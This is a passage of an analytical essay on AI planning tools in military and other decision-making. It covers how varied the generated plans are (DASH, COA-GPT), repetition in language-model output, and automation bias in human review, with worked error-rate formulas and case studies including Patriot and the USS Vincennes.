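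Even so, the gap between 48% and 97% is large enough to affect how much choice a commander really has. If a staff drafts three plans and each independently has a 48% chance of being workable, there is about a 14% chance that none of them is. At 97%, that chance is almost zero. Software could therefore widen the real choice by making more of the plans workable, even if it adds no new ideas.

Henley also writes that the tools provide "diverse strategies", but gives no figure for diversity. Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that could attack along several routes, each with its own risks and its own needs for refuelling, intelligence and suppression of air defences. These differences matter to an officer choosing a route, who might count five routes as five separate clusters, but a general deciding whether to bomb at all would count them as one.

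In May 2026, the Air Force linked several kinds of tool in a larger trial called MASH, described in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026). One tool recommended actions that could be taken against a target, another ranked the capabilities suited to each action, and a third built a full plan around each ranked pair of action and capability. The variety of the finished plans therefore depends heavily on the initial list of actions. If that list contains only strikes, the later tools can only find more ways to strike. Ohlund's stated aim was for computers to consider every possible effect across air, space, cyber and other domains. If the tools achieved this, the initial list would be broad.

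Henley reports a marked rise in the "volume and quality" of the plans during the second week. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that the data analysis was still under way, but that the trial had confirmed the potential to increase the number of viable options. A captain who took part said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six in that time. The team used this speed to complete more tasks rather than to find more options for each one.

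The trials may be moving towards problems where variety matters more. After a later DASH sprint in July 2026, Ohlund said that future work would present ambiguous problems with trade-offs and no perfect answer, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, said of the 2025 trials that AI lets battle managers "consider more options faster", according to Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*. The published figures support both "more" and "faster", but none of these accounts measures how much the options differed, so they don't show whether commanders had more ideas to choose from. If the Air Force kept the plans, its researchers could still measure this by grouping similar plans and counting the groups.

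### COA-GPT

COA-GPT is an experimental planner from the US Army Research Laboratory, and its designers have published their method in much more detail than the DASH vendors have (Goecks and Waytowich, *COA-GPT*, 2024). It uses GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that newer ones have long since surpassed. Standing instructions tell the model to act as a commander's assistant and include short excerpts of military doctrine and a list of permitted orders. The user then supplies the mission, the terrain and the position of every unit. The model writes a plan with a name, a short description and one order for each friendly unit. The commander can request changes in ordinary language, and the software simulates the plan once the commander approves it.

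The test used a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river with four bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. A plan earned 10 points for each friendly unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 points for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat back over a bridge.

Each version of COA-GPT wrote five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times. Before any human feedback, the text-only version beat the earlier AI methods on average. With feedback, the best version scored 3.4% below a human expert. But its plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because each unit received a single order at the start and followed it throughout, while the expert and the other programs could keep adjusting.

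The instructions require each course of action to "differ significantly from the others", but the request printed in the paper's appendix is for a single course of action. If the model wrote the five plans in separate sessions, it couldn't compare them with each other. The paper doesn't measure how different the plans were, but the spread in their scores is indirect evidence. Goecks and Waytowich attribute that spread to the diversity of the plans, because the game is mostly deterministic. The spread narrowed as the plans received human feedback, which is unsurprising because the feedback was the same two instructions every time. Scores are still a poor measure of variety, because a northern and a southern crossing can earn the same number of points.

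The list of permitted orders limits variety more severely. A unit can attack-move, which means moving to a point and fighting whatever it meets on the way, or it can attack a particular enemy unit. There is no order to wait or withdraw, although the model could in effect hold a unit back by ordering it to attack-move to its current position. The doctrine excerpts mention retrograde operations, which include withdrawals, but the scoring penalises retreating over a bridge. The mission statement also requires the use of several bridges, which rules out sending the whole force across one. A stronger language model would face the same limits until somebody changed the permitted orders and the mission.

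Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, focuses on the scoring in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*. He compares COA-GPT's count of enemy losses with the body counts that American commanders reported in Vietnam when Robert McNamara was defence secretary. He thinks the plan that kills the most enemies may look best even when there is a better manoeuvre, such as an encirclement that avoids unnecessary losses. The scores also leave out the will of the enemy and of civilians, as well as long-term consequences. He adds that the simulation has no friction, Clausewitz's term for the accidents and confusion that upset plans in war, because the system has the location of every unit and every action has a clear effect.

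This is a fair criticism of using the scores to choose a plan. It explains less convincingly why the model might fail to propose an encirclement, because the simulation scored the plans only after the model had written them. The score would rule out an encirclement only if somebody used it to choose a plan. As a remedy, Gallitelli proposes a second version that attaches confidence estimates and ranges of risk to each plan and can revise a plan during the operation.

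He also says that a system like COA-GPT can generate dozens of alternatives with different manoeuvres, main efforts and levels of risk, while a staff can usually evaluate two or three. That may be possible, but the experiment doesn't show it, because the researchers generated five plans per version and didn't measure how much they differed.

### Repetition in language-model output

Studies of language models outside the military find that the models strongly tend to repeat themselves, which researchers often call mode collapse. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of more than 70 models, examined answers to 100 open-ended questions. The researchers converted the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and averaged the similarity between pairs. This is the mean-distance method with similarity in place of distance. Models repeated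 themselves, and different models often gave very similar answers, sometimes with long stretches of identical wording.

Models repeat themselves even when the task asks for variety. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested six models on the Divergent Association Task, which asks for words as unrelated to one another as possible. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up about a quarter of its output. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most frequent words in all three model families tested. The paper also tested two ways of adjusting the models' internal workings to make longer answers less alike, but these reduced similarity by only 2.4% to 6.6%.

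*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) gives a more mixed picture, based on about 1.1 million poems by 16 models. The models overused a small stock of words, opening phrases and rhymes, but a person who sees only a few samples may find them varied. A commander who sees three plans from one session could get the same impression. Every model also had a "long tail" of less common output, which measures of average similarity can hide. The favourite words depended on the model's family, its size and the prompt, so asking several models might add some variety. Researchers are still debating the evidence, and *The One-Word Census* (2026), which covers 105 models, cites a paper that re-evaluates the findings on open-ended questions.

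The best argument that producing many plans can increase variety is that it can turn up options the model rarely proposes. Suppose a model proposes the southern ford in only 2% of its drafts. If the drafts are independent, the chance of seeing the ford at least once is about 6% with three drafts and 99.8% with 300. Software that writes 300 drafts could therefore widen the choice considerably if it shows one from each cluster, but it may well omit the ford again if it shows only the three highest-ranked drafts. If the program cannot represent waiting as an option, it will never propose it, however many drafts it writes.

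Unlike military planning, writing poems and word lists involves no fuel limits or enemy, and nothing in the task rules out the obvious answer. Given a detailed map, a model might produce different plans for different rivers. In business-strategy experiments by Romasanta and colleagues, however, company details barely changed the models' choices, which gives some reason to doubt this, although those models weren't drafting their own plans.

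### When software chooses or predicts

Varied options don't help much if the person, or an agent acting for her, always picks the usual one. Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, studied language-model agents that choose on people's behalf. For each of 1,000 American Facebook users, they had GPT-4o choose repeatedly between two pages the user already followed. A generic agent was given no information about the user, while a personalised one was given details of her interests and a summary of her posts. For comparison, the researchers picked one page from each pair at random.

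Both agents favoured more popular pages, which made the choices less distinctive. This shift was about 0.2 standard deviations for the generic agent and less than 0.1 for the personalised one. The personalised agent narrowed the range of topics more, by about 0.3 standard deviations compared with 0.2 for the generic agent. The generic agent slightly increased diversity on another measure, based on the psychological profiles of the pages' followers.

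In a second experiment, 348 people chose films, books or podcasts from catalogues of 150, and agents chose from the same catalogues. The generic agent's selections were far more conventional than people's own. The personalised agent's selections were more distinctive than people's, contrary to the first study. The experiment also presented the catalogue in random order, sorted by a generic model or sorted by a personalised one, but the order made almost no difference to how distinctive or diverse people's own choices were. This is mildly reassuring about rankings that leave every option visible, at least when people have time to browse and are not under threat.

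These are matters of taste, and a popular film may be a good choice. With a popular military plan, however, the enemy is more likely to expect it. The agents in both studies also made the final choice themselves, whereas a decision-support system leaves it to the overseer. By analogy, a planning tool tuned to one commander's past decisions might produce plans unlike those of other headquarters but very like his own previous ones. Nobody can infer the size of such an effect from data on Facebook pages. Still, Matz and colleagues show that variety is fairly easy to measure. For the catalogues, they measured how evenly the choices were spread over categories and the average distance between embeddings. The Air Force could do much the same with plans.

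A prediction may also influence a choice, even without a recommendation. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this with 1,305 participants using a version of Newcomb's paradox. In the main task, participants could take both boxes or only box B. Box A always held $1, and box B held either $3 or nothing. The experimenters told some participants that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take B alone. Because the contents were already fixed, taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only box B.

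In the first study, 41% of participants gave up the certain dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had supposedly filled the box. In the second, the figures were 42–45% and about 15%. Across both studies, the AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. The predictions were not real, so the effect came entirely from what people believed. In a later study with five rounds, 31% still took only box B in the last round, even though the supposed AI had predicted every time that they would take both.

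Naito and Shirado don't regard taking only box B as simply irrational, because a person who believes that the AI can foresee her choice may treat that choice as evidence that the box is full. "Narrowing the futures" is their interpretation of how people reasoned, not a count of options, since both choices remained visible throughout.

Military and financial planners mostly use AI to predict enemies or markets, not their own decisions. Naito and Shirado's experiment is more relevant to planning when software predicts what its user will do. If a screen shows that a committee will probably keep its current portfolio, members might be discouraged from seriously considering a sale. Human predictions can have the same effect. In the experiment, which used short stories about job interviews, mobile data coupons and freelance work, participants gave up a sure benefit in 27% of choices after an AI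 prediction, 37% after a human expert's prediction, and 11% without any prediction. These figures suggest that a respected chief of staff who says "the general will never agree to wait" could discourage the option of waiting at least as much as software would.

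## Automation bias and when following a system is reasonable

Even when the software displays a good option, the overseer may pass it over because the software recommends another. Suppose a planning system recommends crossing a river at the northern bridge, and the officer in charge approves the plan although she thinks the southern ford is better. Nobody can tell from the approval alone whether she trusted the system too much, because that depends on how often the system is right, how often she is, and what else she knew.

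### A benchmark for reliance

Whether her approval was automation bias depends on how much reliance the system's accuracy warrants. As a simple case, assume that exactly one of the two crossings will work and that both looked equally likely at the start. The system picks the right one 90% of the time, the officer picks it 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated.

The system is right and the officer wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, and the reverse is true with probability 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. When they disagree, the system is therefore right three times out of four, so the officer should approve the bridge even though her own analysis favours the ford. Under these assumptions, a person should follow the system whenever it is more accurate than she is, even if only slightly.

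Now a patrol reports that the bridge won't carry tanks. Such reports are right 80% of the time, and neither the system nor the officer had taken this one into account. The chance of getting this report was 20% if the system is right and 80% if it is wrong. Multiplying these by the earlier probabilities gives 0.225 × 0.2 = 0.045 for the system being right and 0.075 × 0.8 = 0.06 for it being wrong, so the chance that it is right falls to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.06), or about 43%. The officer should now choose the ford. It was reasonable to approve the bridge before the report arrived, but approving it afterwards on the assumption that the software must be right is automation bias.

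The 90% also has to apply to the case at hand. A system might be right about 95% of crossings in dry weather and only 60% during floods, so an officer who uses the overall average during a flood will follow the system too often. The calculation also fails if the officer and the system worked from the same outdated map, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

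She might also have approved the bridge because of her orders. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, separate automation bias from cases in which standing procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They attribute the second problem to decisions higher up in the organisation, and retraining the officer wouldn't solve it.

Another possible cause is anchoring, in which people tend to rely too heavily on the first suggestion they receive, whatever its source. If the first casualty estimate the officer sees is 40, her own estimate may stay close to 40 whether the figure came from a program or from a major. Experimenters can separate anchoring from automation bias by giving two groups the same suggestion and telling one group that it came from a person and the other that it came from a machine.

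Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that even a term like "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people err when they use computer support. For example, an officer who missed the patrol's report among fifty other messages may not have trusted the software much. Alberdi et al. also argue that the usual responses, training and new procedures, don't address all the causes.

Algorithm aversion is rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgment. The officer would have shown it if she had insisted on the ford before the patrol reported. The same person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. She might accept wrong recommendations about fuel because the subject bores her, and reject correct ones about river crossings because she considers herself an expert on them.

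### Errors of omission and commission

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias for NASA in the 1990s. The best-known experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design in detail.

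Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map and respond when a gauge's needle entered a red zone. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do.

The aid announced 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always accurate. A student who checked the map and gauges, which were on the same screen, could therefore be certain when the aid was wrong.

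An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no alert. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%) of the same six. An error of commission is acting on wrong automated advice. Students followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

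When asked, the students estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. They underrated the aid but still followed it when the gauges showed it was wrong, so asking users how much they trust a system is evidently a poor way to find out how they'll use it.

Experienced pilots showed a similar gap between opinion and action. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit computer falsely announced an engine fire. During preparation, the experimenters reminded the pilots of five other available indicators of fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the computer's message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

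In a study of airline-type simulations, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. Accident investigators who rely on interviews may therefore hear about checks that nobody made.

These results are often taken to mean that the aid made the students worse at the task. Skitka's figures are more favourable to it:

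| What the aid did | Events | Average correct, no aid | Average correct, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All events | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The unaided students received no wrong instructions, and their total score implies that Skitka counted all six of those events as correct for them. The aid raised the number of correct responses by about 11 on ordinary events and lowered it by about six on the events where it failed. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, the unaided students outperformed the others, but they did so only on the events where the aid failed.

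The students were better off without the aid if a mistake made when it fails is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary one. That could easily be the case in a cockpit, where shutting down a healthy engine is more dangerous than reporting a position late.

### When review reduces errors

Many rules require a person to check a system's output, presumably because a second look should catch some errors. A reviewer can also introduce errors by overriding output that was correct. If the system errs at rate e, the overseer catches a share c of its errors, and she wrongly overrides a share f of its correct outputs, then

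final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

The first part is the system errors she let through, and the second is the errors she added. Automation bias lowers c, and algorithm aversion raises f.

Suppose the system is wrong in 10% of cases, and the overseer catches 40% of its errors but also overrides 5% of its correct outputs. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong, and she lets 60 of those through. She also overrides 45 of the 900 correct ones. That leaves 105 errors, or 10.5%, slightly more than if she had approved everything.

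Review reduces the error rate only if the errors caught outnumber the errors added, so ec must be greater than (1 − e)f. Rearranging gives

c/f > (1 − e)/e.

With e at 10%, the overseer has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. This overseer is only eight times as likely. The requirement rises quickly as the system improves:

| System's error rate | Error rate after her review | c/f needed for review to help |
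|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 4 |
| 10% | 10.5% | 9 |
| 5% | 7.75% | 19 |
| 1% | 5.55% | 99 |

The same overseer reduces errors when the system is poor and adds them when it is good. When the system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the final error rate falls by only about half, because she now introduces most of the remaining errors. In practice she would probably override less often as she learned that the system was good, but she would probably also catch a smaller share of its errors.

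The 1999 experiment comes close to this example. If the 12 events on which the aid failed count as its errors, e was 12%. The students responded correctly to an average of 5.6 of those 12, so c was about 47%, and they failed on about 5.6% of the events that the aid had announced correctly. Their final error rate was 11.3%. A student who followed every prompt from the aid and did nothing without one would have had an error rate of 12%, so the students' monitoring added less than one correct response per hundred events. The comparison is rough because some of the failures on correctly announced events must have been slips at the keys rather than deliberate overrides.

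This does not show that an organisation should abolish review. An overseer who would be wrong 25% of the time without the system is wrong only 10.5% of the time with it, so the combination can be worthwhile even if her checking adds nothing. The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. If approving a strike on the wrong vehicle is ten times as bad as cancelling a strike on the right one, review is worthwhile when c/f exceeds 0.9 rather than 9, and our overseer easily exceeds that lower threshold.

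Review also helps less than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that catching an error leads to the right answer. That is true when there are only two possible answers, but an officer who correctly rejects a bad river crossing may replace it with another bad one. If that happens half the time, an overseer who catches 40% of errors corrects only 20% of them.

A general instruction to be more sceptical can also increase errors. Suppose it makes her catch 60% of the system's errors but also override 10% of its correct outputs. With e at 10%, the final error rate rises from 10.5% to 13%. If she caught 60% because she had become better at telling good outputs from bad ones, and f stayed at 5%, the rate would fall to 8.5%.

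She can also save her attention for the cases in which the system is least reliable. A system with an average error rate of 10% might be wrong in 2.5% of ordinary cases, which make up 80% of the total, and in 40% of difficult ones. If she follows it in the ordinary cases and reviews the difficult ones, again catching 40% of its errors and spoiling 5% of its correct answers, the final error rate is 7.4%. This is better than approving everything or reviewing everything. It is also roughly what calibrated reliance means, which is following a system as often as its accuracy in the case at hand justifies. This approach works only if someone can tell in advance which cases are difficult.

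All these figures are easier to obtain in a laboratory than in a headquarters. A bank can compare thousands of past forecasts with what happened, but a commander never learns whether crossing at the southern ford would have worked, so nobody can reliably measure e for campaign plans.

### Aircraft identification: the public and West Point cadets

The main evidence on military decisions comes from two survey experiments. In the first, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to use the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's.

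After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant had ten test rounds, with ten or seven seconds to identify each aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then gave its own identification, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random.

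Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they could. With AI advice, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI (a mixture of knowledge, familiarity and experience), peaked at 25% for those with more, and dropped to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They interpret the initial rate as aversion to AI, the peak as automation bias, and the final rate as close to the right level of reliance.

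The data don't quite establish that interpretation. The advice was right or wrong at random, so whether people changed their answers doesn't show whether they judged it well. The people with the most AI background might have changed their answers least because they judged the advice well or because they were stubborn. The participants also had good reason to accept help. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 2.5. By the river-crossing benchmark, someone who does hardly better than chance should follow almost any adviser she believes is competent.

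In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were taking a compulsory course in international relations and received a very small amount of extra course credit for completing the survey. Of those invited, 45% completed it.

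Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with an AI adviser, where the aircraft's features were visible enough to check. They counted each time a participant changed an answer to match wrong advice. This happened in 20 of the cadets' 516 trials (3.9%) and 143 of the civilians' 1,592 (9.0%).

They also counted algorithm aversion, defined as not following correct advice, in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians'. Taken at face value, these figures mean both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, as the paper concludes.

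The denominators make that conclusion doubtful. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions in a round involved an AI adviser, so about 524 easier rounds should have had one. The paper's figure of 516 therefore appears to include trials with both correct and incorrect advice. Only about half, or 258, would have had correct advice, and the 229 cases of supposed aversion are 89% of that number. The corresponding figure for civilians is 90%.

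The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so they can hardly have disagreed with correct advice that often. The count probably includes many people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice. If so, the 45% doesn't measure aversion and can't be compared with the rate of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues concede only that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

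The result on automation bias is more reliable. A separate analysis used only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and beliefs about it. It estimated that cadets changed to the wrong answer in 8.3% of these trials (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and civilians in 18.2% (15.0–21.3%). These figures are better to quote, but they may still understate how often people whose first answer was right switched to the wrong one, because people whose first answer was already wrong could not make that switch.

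The cadets also paid more attention to how well the researchers said the adviser had been trained. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with a well-trained adviser and 4.6% with one still in training, while the civilians' rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. (These rates come from the paper's text; its summary statistics show overall rates about twice as high, without explanation.) The cadets' attention to training is encouraging because the description of it was the only clue to the adviser's reliability. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference to either group, so some of what the study calls automation bias may be a general willingness to take advice.

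Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and exposure to AI helped the cadets, although they say they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the idea that exposure to AI helped, since background in AI did not predict who accepted wrong advice once the other factors were included. Skill may also explain the difference, since the civilians got only 52% of the practice rounds right and so had less reason than the cadets to stick to their answers. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five two-choice questions are a rather crude measure of skill.

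The researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used chatbots. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the identification task did not change. The civilians came from nine countries, and 43% were men, compared with 72% of the cadets. The cadets had not yet commanded anything, and identifying a plane in ten seconds is very different from choosing a campaign plan. The task had only two possible answers, so advice that contradicted a participant's answer also revealed the alternative. The experiment could not detect errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers.

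Even with those limits, the study is useful because few experiments on automation bias have tested military personnel. It suggests that the high rates found among the public may not apply to trained officers, but it gives no reason to think they are immune.

### Teachers and wrong marks

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested people doing their own job, which neither aircraft study did. They asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark that was obviously wrong. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five elements, a list of which elements were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, the student had four elements right and deserved 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right and deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI grading system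 had.

The researchers measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the correct one. In the harsh version, the average distance was about 1.4 points when the mark was labeled as a colleague's and 1.6 when it was labeled as AI's. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22% of the distance under the colleague label. In the lenient version, the label made no statistically significant difference.

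So experts deferred more to the machine, but only when it was too strict. The extra deference was small compared with the error that remained under either label. A teacher who left the harsh mark alone would have been 3 points off, so the averages suggest that teachers typically corrected only about half the error, whoever had supposedly made it. Anchoring probably explains some of the remaining error, but the experiment cannot show how much because it had no group that graded without a suggested mark. Some teachers may also have marked more strictly than the official key.

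Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the difference in the harsh version to how teachers rated the grader's ability and responsibility. But on average, teachers rated the algorithm less favourably than the human colleague in both versions. This should have made them correct the algorithm more, so the explanation is hard to reconcile with the averages. The evidence that the label had an effect is more convincing than this explanation for it.

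Younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology deferred most. In the West Point results, by contrast, the group with more background in AI was misled less. The participants in the two studies differ in many other ways, but an organisation shouldn't assume that its keenest users of AI will be its best reviewers.

### Checking emissions figures

Financial analysts often have to check data that software has extracted from documents. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this kind of task with 2,784 people recruited online in the United States. Participants looked at tables from company reports and checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted. An investor who chooses companies by their emissions could well depend on such figures.

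The researchers studied two errors reviewers can make in such a check. A reviewer who undercorrects leaves a wrong figure in place, which corresponds to a low c in the review formula. A reviewer who overcorrects changes a correct figure, which corresponds to a high f. Some participants had to supply the correct figure when they flagged an error, while others only had to flag it.

The extra step made people less active as reviewers and more likely to accept wrong figures. This seems important for planning, where rejecting a recommendation can create a lot of work. Approving a proposed portfolio takes a minute, but an analyst who rejects it may have to build another and defend it to the committee. A low number of rejections might then result from the workload and be weak evidence of either the portfolio's quality or the analyst's trust in the software.

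Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured, including demographic characteristics. The researchers measured these attitudes in a seemingly unrelated survey a week before the task. People sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation relied on it too much. The higher overall accuracy matters because a sceptic could catch more errors by rejecting everything. But the researchers didn't assign these attitudes, so careful people may just be more likely to be sceptical. The result doesn't show that making a trusting analyst more sceptical would make her more accurate.

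Beck and colleagues also note that agreement between reviewers can be a poor measure of quality when both start from the same AI suggestion, because the suggestion can pull both towards the same mistake. They cite earlier research which found that errors in this sort of work are more systematic than the errors people make on their own. Similarly, if all the members of a committee read the same recommendation before forming a view, their unanimous vote may be worth little more than one opinion.

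### Why the rates differ

The students in 1999 followed 65% of wrong instructions, and the cadets changed to a wrong answer in about 8% of trials. These figures measure somewhat different behaviours, and neither measures a fixed human tendency. The cadets had already given an answer when the advice arrived, so following it meant abandoning their own judgment. The students received an instruction while they were busy with something else and may not have formed an opinion.

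Whether people check a system's advice depends partly on how busy they are and how hard it is to check. In the 1999 experiment, participants could always see gauges that showed for certain when the aid was wrong, but they had to look away from the joystick task to read them. An officer with many other duties is in a similar position. Ease of checking isn't enough on its own, since the Greek teachers had a list of right and wrong answers in front of them and still left much of the error uncorrected. Planners often have nothing as decisive as a gauge. The reviewer of a campaign plan has to weigh conflicting reports, and she can nearly always find one that supports the recommendation.

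**Time.** In the 9,000-person survey, participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds when the advice came from AI. Those rounds differed in both time and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the study cannot isolate the effect of time pressure. Beck and colleagues cite another experiment in which less time increased anchoring on AI suggestions. Deferring to the system more often under time pressure can be sensible, because people become less accurate while the system may not. But they may also stop looking for evidence that the system is wrong.

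Expertise in a task should reduce unwarranted reliance on a system, because a person who is usually right needs better reasons to defer to it. Consistent with this, people in the survey of the public who did well during practice changed their answers less. But professional pilots shut down a healthy engine, and experienced teachers accepted marks that were too low. Experts are also more confident in their own opinions, so they could reject good advice. Expertise in AI may not carry over to the subject of the decision, since a data scientist may understand how a model works without knowing whether a particular bridge can hold a tank.

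Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for accuracy, which had no consistent effect. In the study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect either, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. Perhaps a sense of responsibility improves checking but is difficult to create by instruction, or perhaps careful pilots are more likely to say they feel it. The stakes in the other experiments were tiny. For example, each Greek teacher who finished the survey earned €0.50 for charity. Commanders and fund managers have far more to lose, which could make them check more carefully, but could also make them reluctant to overrule a system that someone might later cite against them.

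Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system's accuracy was constantly very high than when it varied. Beck and colleagues cite research showing that people who have just seen an algorithm fail tend to avoid it, even when it still outperforms humans. They also cite a study in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. An officer who sees a bad recommendation in her first week may therefore treat the same software very differently from a colleague who first sees one in his sixth month.

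Reviewers also find few errors when a system is good. Suppose each check takes three minutes and has a 40% chance of catching an error if there is one. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases, a reviewer finds one error every 25 checks on average, or every 75 minutes. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, she finds one every 250 checks, or every twelve and a half hours. Many people would stop looking closely long before then. They would probably be right to if an error affected only one spreadsheet cell, but preventing a strike on the wrong building is well worth twelve and a half hours of checking.

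## Human approval in military operations

Commanders who use AI in targeting often stress that a person approves every strike. That can mean formal approval, where an authorised person gave the go-ahead, or effective approval, where that person could have noticed a serious error and stopped the strike.

When an officer formally approves every recommendation, the outcome is what the software would have produced alone. Her approval becomes effective only when she rejects wrong recommendations more often than right ones.

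To judge a system's recommendation for herself, an officer needs time to examine the case, some information from outside the system and its sources, and the competence to interpret it. She also needs the authority to refuse and must face no penalty for refusing. These last two conditions are separate, because a major may have the authority to reject a target and still expect to lose a promotion if she does. Meeting all five conditions doesn't ensure a good decision, but if one is missing, approval can easily become a formality.

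### Patriot and the Vincennes

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air defence systems that track incoming aircraft and missiles and can fire at them without human input. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two because the services governed similar systems very differently.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement mode, in which the system fires unless someone halts it, the default for Patriot crews. The guidance stressed how little time a crew has to decide about a ballistic missile. During the invasion of Iraq the following year, Patriot units misclassified two coalition aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. But in some of that war's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track.

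That operator had the authority to refuse, since a Patriot in semi-automatic mode fires only with a person's approval. He also had some independent information. Crews could identify a track manually from its position, speed and electronic emissions, and they had human observations that contradicted the system. But they lacked time and the right training. Critics said their training consisted more of rote drills than of practice in judgment. Waiting was also dangerous, because a crew that hesitates over a real missile may die.

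The operators made an error of commission, a form of automation bias, but they were following the Army's lead. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, found a series of human and machine failures and blamed the operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had added to the crews' trust. Kahn and colleagues quote one researcher's conclusion that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is in practice a fully automatic one.

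The Navy relied more on people. Several sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do it manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Later analysis found that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. By that account, the crew would not have fired if it had simply followed the system.

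The Vincennes crew apparently misread their displays or never took in the correct data, rather than weighing the data and dismissing them. The case is therefore not quite an example of humans rejecting good machine advice, though people sometimes cite it as one. The crew had authority, training and accurate information, but they probably expected an attack and interpreted the track accordingly. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, a year earlier.

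Human-centred procedures can also have a dangerous default. Under a 1991 Navy training manual, crews were to assume that a contact was an enemy if it didn't answer the identification signal correctly and time was short. The manual came too late to influence the Vincennes crew, but an officer who follows such a rule exercises no more judgment than a Patriot crew in automatic mode.

### Lavender

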